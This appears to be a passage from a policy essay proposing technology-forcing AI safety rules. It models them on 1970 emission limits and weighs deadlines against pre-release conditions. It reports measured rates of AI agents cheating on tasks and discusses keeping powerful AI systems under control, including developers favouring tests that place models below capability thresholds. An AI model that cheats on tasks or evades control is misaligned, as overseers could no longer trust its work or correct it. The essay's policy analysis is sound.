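| Metric | Agents may cheat on no more than 0.4% of tasks, half the best score in Gray Swan's December 2026 results | The 1970 tailpipe limits, which Congress defined as a cut from existing levels |
| Test body | NIST runs 2,500 new, secret scenarios and also checks samples of ordinary use | EPA's certification test, and the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11 |
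| Outside suppliers | Any company can have its safeguard tested on a frontier model, and NIST publishes the result | California's certification of outsiders' devices in 1964, and EPA's 1972 hearings |
| Date | 0.8% from January 2028 and 0.4% from January 2029 | The stepped cuts in the ozone treaty |
| Penalty | A developer that fails can't release a more capable agent until it passes, but can keep selling its current ones | The Clean Air Act's penalty for selling new cars without a certificate |
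| Grounds for delay | One delay of six months, only if no developer has passed, with an interim limit | EPA's 1973 suspension |
| Revision | NIST reviews the limit every year and can tighten it with a year's notice, but only Congress can loosen it | The ozone treaty's adjustments, and the 1970 Act, which left long delays to Congress |

An agent would try each of the 2,500 scenarios once and pass if it cheated in no more than four. An agent with a true cheating rate of 0.4 percent would cheat ten times on average and have only about a 3 percent chance of passing. To pass about 95 percent of the time, an agent would need a true rate of 0.08 percent, which means cheating twice on average. That rate is a tenth of the best score in December 2026, so the rule would in practice require the leading developer to cut its cheating rate by 90 percent, as Congress required carmakers to cut emissions in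 1970.

The new scenarios might be easier or harder than Gray Swan's, so NIST would first have to test existing models on similar ones and adjust the limits to match. Writing 2,500 scenarios, 100 times as many as Gray Swan used, would also be expensive. An agent that did nothing would never cheat, so the test would have to require a reasonable amount of finished work.

The penalty is deliberately mild because a government is more likely to hold back a new product than to switch off one that millions of people use, which gives developers more reason to believe the threat. Leaving current agents on sale is a form of grandfathering, which kept old coal plants running for decades. Grandfathering should matter less here because customers usually want newer models within months. A hosted model is also much easier to replace than a car, although a developer can't recall a model whose weights people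 have already downloaded.

If the rule allows a delay only when no developer has passed, it protects a company that gets ahead, which was the D.C. Circuit's concern about Ford in 1973. But it also gives developers a reason to fail together. The rule would therefore need a ban on agreements to hold back safety methods, similar to the carmakers' 1969 settlement, with an exception for joint research.

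### What two economic models predict

Two recent papers use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. In both, one company provides a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for particular uses.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, assume that customers pay more for a safer product and that each further improvement costs more than the last. The provider moves first, and then a specialist can add more safety. With prices and costs set to 1, and the revenue split equally:

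provider's profit = 0.5 × final safety − (provider's safety)²

specialist's profit = 0.5 × final safety − (final safety − provider's safety)²

The table shows how each company responds to different safety floors.

| | Provider's safety | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
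| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule, because the provider stops spending on safety once the law requires the specialist to do the work. If the split of revenue stayed fixed, a floor of 0.4 would reduce safety more, to 0.4. With suitable floors for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company already wanted the other to do more, but neither could trust the other's promise until the law made it binding.

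Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires in this way however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also prove that a floor can't backfire if it is at least as high as the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. A technology-forcing target is higher than that by definition. Their result therefore counts against weak rules that apply only to companies adapting AI models much more than against demanding rules for the original developers.

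Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring at all. In this model several firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, compete for customers and all use the same provider. Accidents become rarer as the companies collect more safety data:

cost per unit = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, k is the firm's own safety data, and n is the provider's. ρ is less than 1 because the provider's data suits any one firm less well than its own, and β measures how quickly more data helps. For example, if ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own. If the firm then adds 100 of its own and β is 1, its accident costs halve.

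Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every customer but it can't charge for the full benefit. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms never reduces investment. A very strict minimum may make firms stop using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy for the provider could also help, which gives some support to Arbel's tax credits. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

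Neither model includes invention, so neither can show whether a target would force developers to invent new technology. In both, a company can always buy more safety at a known price, whereas a developer facing a technology-forcing target doesn't know whether it can reach it. Both models also assume that the regulator measures safety correctly and never backs down. Each has a single provider, so neither captures a race between frontier developers. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

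### Is any technique close to ready?

Engineers had been working on catalytic converters for nearly twenty years when Congress passed the 1970 Act. Arbel writes that AI has no equivalent yet of the three-point seat belt. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

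Whether a deadline would force the needed invention depends on the target. Cheating rates already range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, so some developers evidently know methods that others don't use, and a further large cut is at least plausible. There is no similar evidence that anyone knows how to prove a superintelligent system will stay under control. A deadline for that proof would be more like the cellulosic fuel quotas, which required something nobody knew how to make in quantity. A government could still ban such systems until the proof exists, but it should not expect to know when the ban would end.

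### Who knows enough to set the number?

AI companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and Arbel points out that much of this knowledge is scattered among teams within the companies. Carmakers had the same advantage over regulators in 1970. EPA reduced it by demanding test results and by listening to suppliers who wanted the emission limits enforced.

The second method is harder to copy. Engelhard could test a converter by fitting it to a car, but an outside company often can't test a new safeguard inside the most capable models, because developers keep the weights secret. The sample rule therefore gives outsiders a right to a test. Embedded evaluators would also help if they could tell the regulator what they learned. According to Amodei, Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

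### Can a deadline keep up?

A five-year deadline could easily apply to AI products that no longer exist by the time it arrives. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow and AI progress as fast. Amodei writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce a working line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

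But carmakers needed years largely because they had to redesign engines and retool factories. AI developers can change a filter or retrain a model much faster, so a deadline of one or two years may be as demanding for them as a five-year deadline was for carmakers. A rule can also apply its limit to whatever model is on sale and use new test scenarios each year. The time it takes to pass or amend the law is a harder problem. An AI agency with something like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure could update an existing measure, but it would still have to ask Congress to add a new one.

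### What about rivals abroad?

The 1970 limits covered every new car sold in the United States, wherever its maker was based, and Honda and Volvo were among the first to show that companies could meet them. A limit on AI products would also apply to foreign sellers. Arbel notes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

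But a sales rule can't reach a foreign government that uses AI for its own purposes, and it can't easily stop people from downloading a model. How much this matters depends on how long the rule holds developers back. Westover thinks the United States is several months ahead of China, and that the lead is worth more than it looks because Chinese developers build on American progress. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy or steal. A safeguard that took six weeks to add would use up little of that lead. But Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China.

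Countries could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions on non-members and apply them to chips or access to AI services. Compliance would be harder to check, because a secret training run leaves much less evidence than illegal CFC-11, which scientists could detect in the air.

### Does the risk of irreversible harm favour a condition?

When carmakers missed their deadlines, Americans breathed more smog for several years. That harmed their health, but the air could improve once the limits took effect. If a developer missed a target for keeping a powerful AI system under control, it might have no later chance to correct the mistake.

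Companies facing a deadline usually keep selling the old product until the date arrives, and an extension lets them sell it for longer. A condition instead blocks anything more dangerous until somebody shows that it is safe. Suppose waiting a year costs society 50, and going ahead without a safeguard carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so going ahead is better. If it would cost 100,000, the expected loss is 1,000, so waiting is much better.

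In 1973 the D.C. Circuit made a similar comparison and favoured giving carmakers more time, but the same reasoning supports a stop when the harm is irreversible. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, partly because people would be unlikely to abandon such a useful technology forever. This is persuasive for the most extreme risks, but less so for ordinary failures, where a delay can easily do more harm than it prevents.

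Westover compares a condition to waiting until a car is near a cliff before braking. Even if a company never releases a model, it may already have developed methods that a foreign government can steal. For the worst risks, a condition would therefore have to apply before training or use inside the company. The sample rule controls only releases, so it would come too late. Auditors under commercial pressure may also accept weak safety cases, giving official approval to companies that continue dangerously.

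The condition also needs a trigger, usually a level of capability, and a trigger can backfire, as it did in the personalised handgun law. A developer that faces new duties once its model crosses a threshold has a reason to prefer tests that place the model below it, so the regulator should run the tests itself.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. A deadline mostly encourages safety progress, while a condition that developers must meet before proceeding uses all three and depends heavily on accurate risk evaluation. Such a condition forces technology only if developers know what result would let them proceed, and nobody can yet tell them that for catastrophic risks. For now, a strict condition on the most dangerous capabilities would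 mainly stop their development. A deadline is better suited to failures that a developer can fix after release, such as cheating on everyday tasks.
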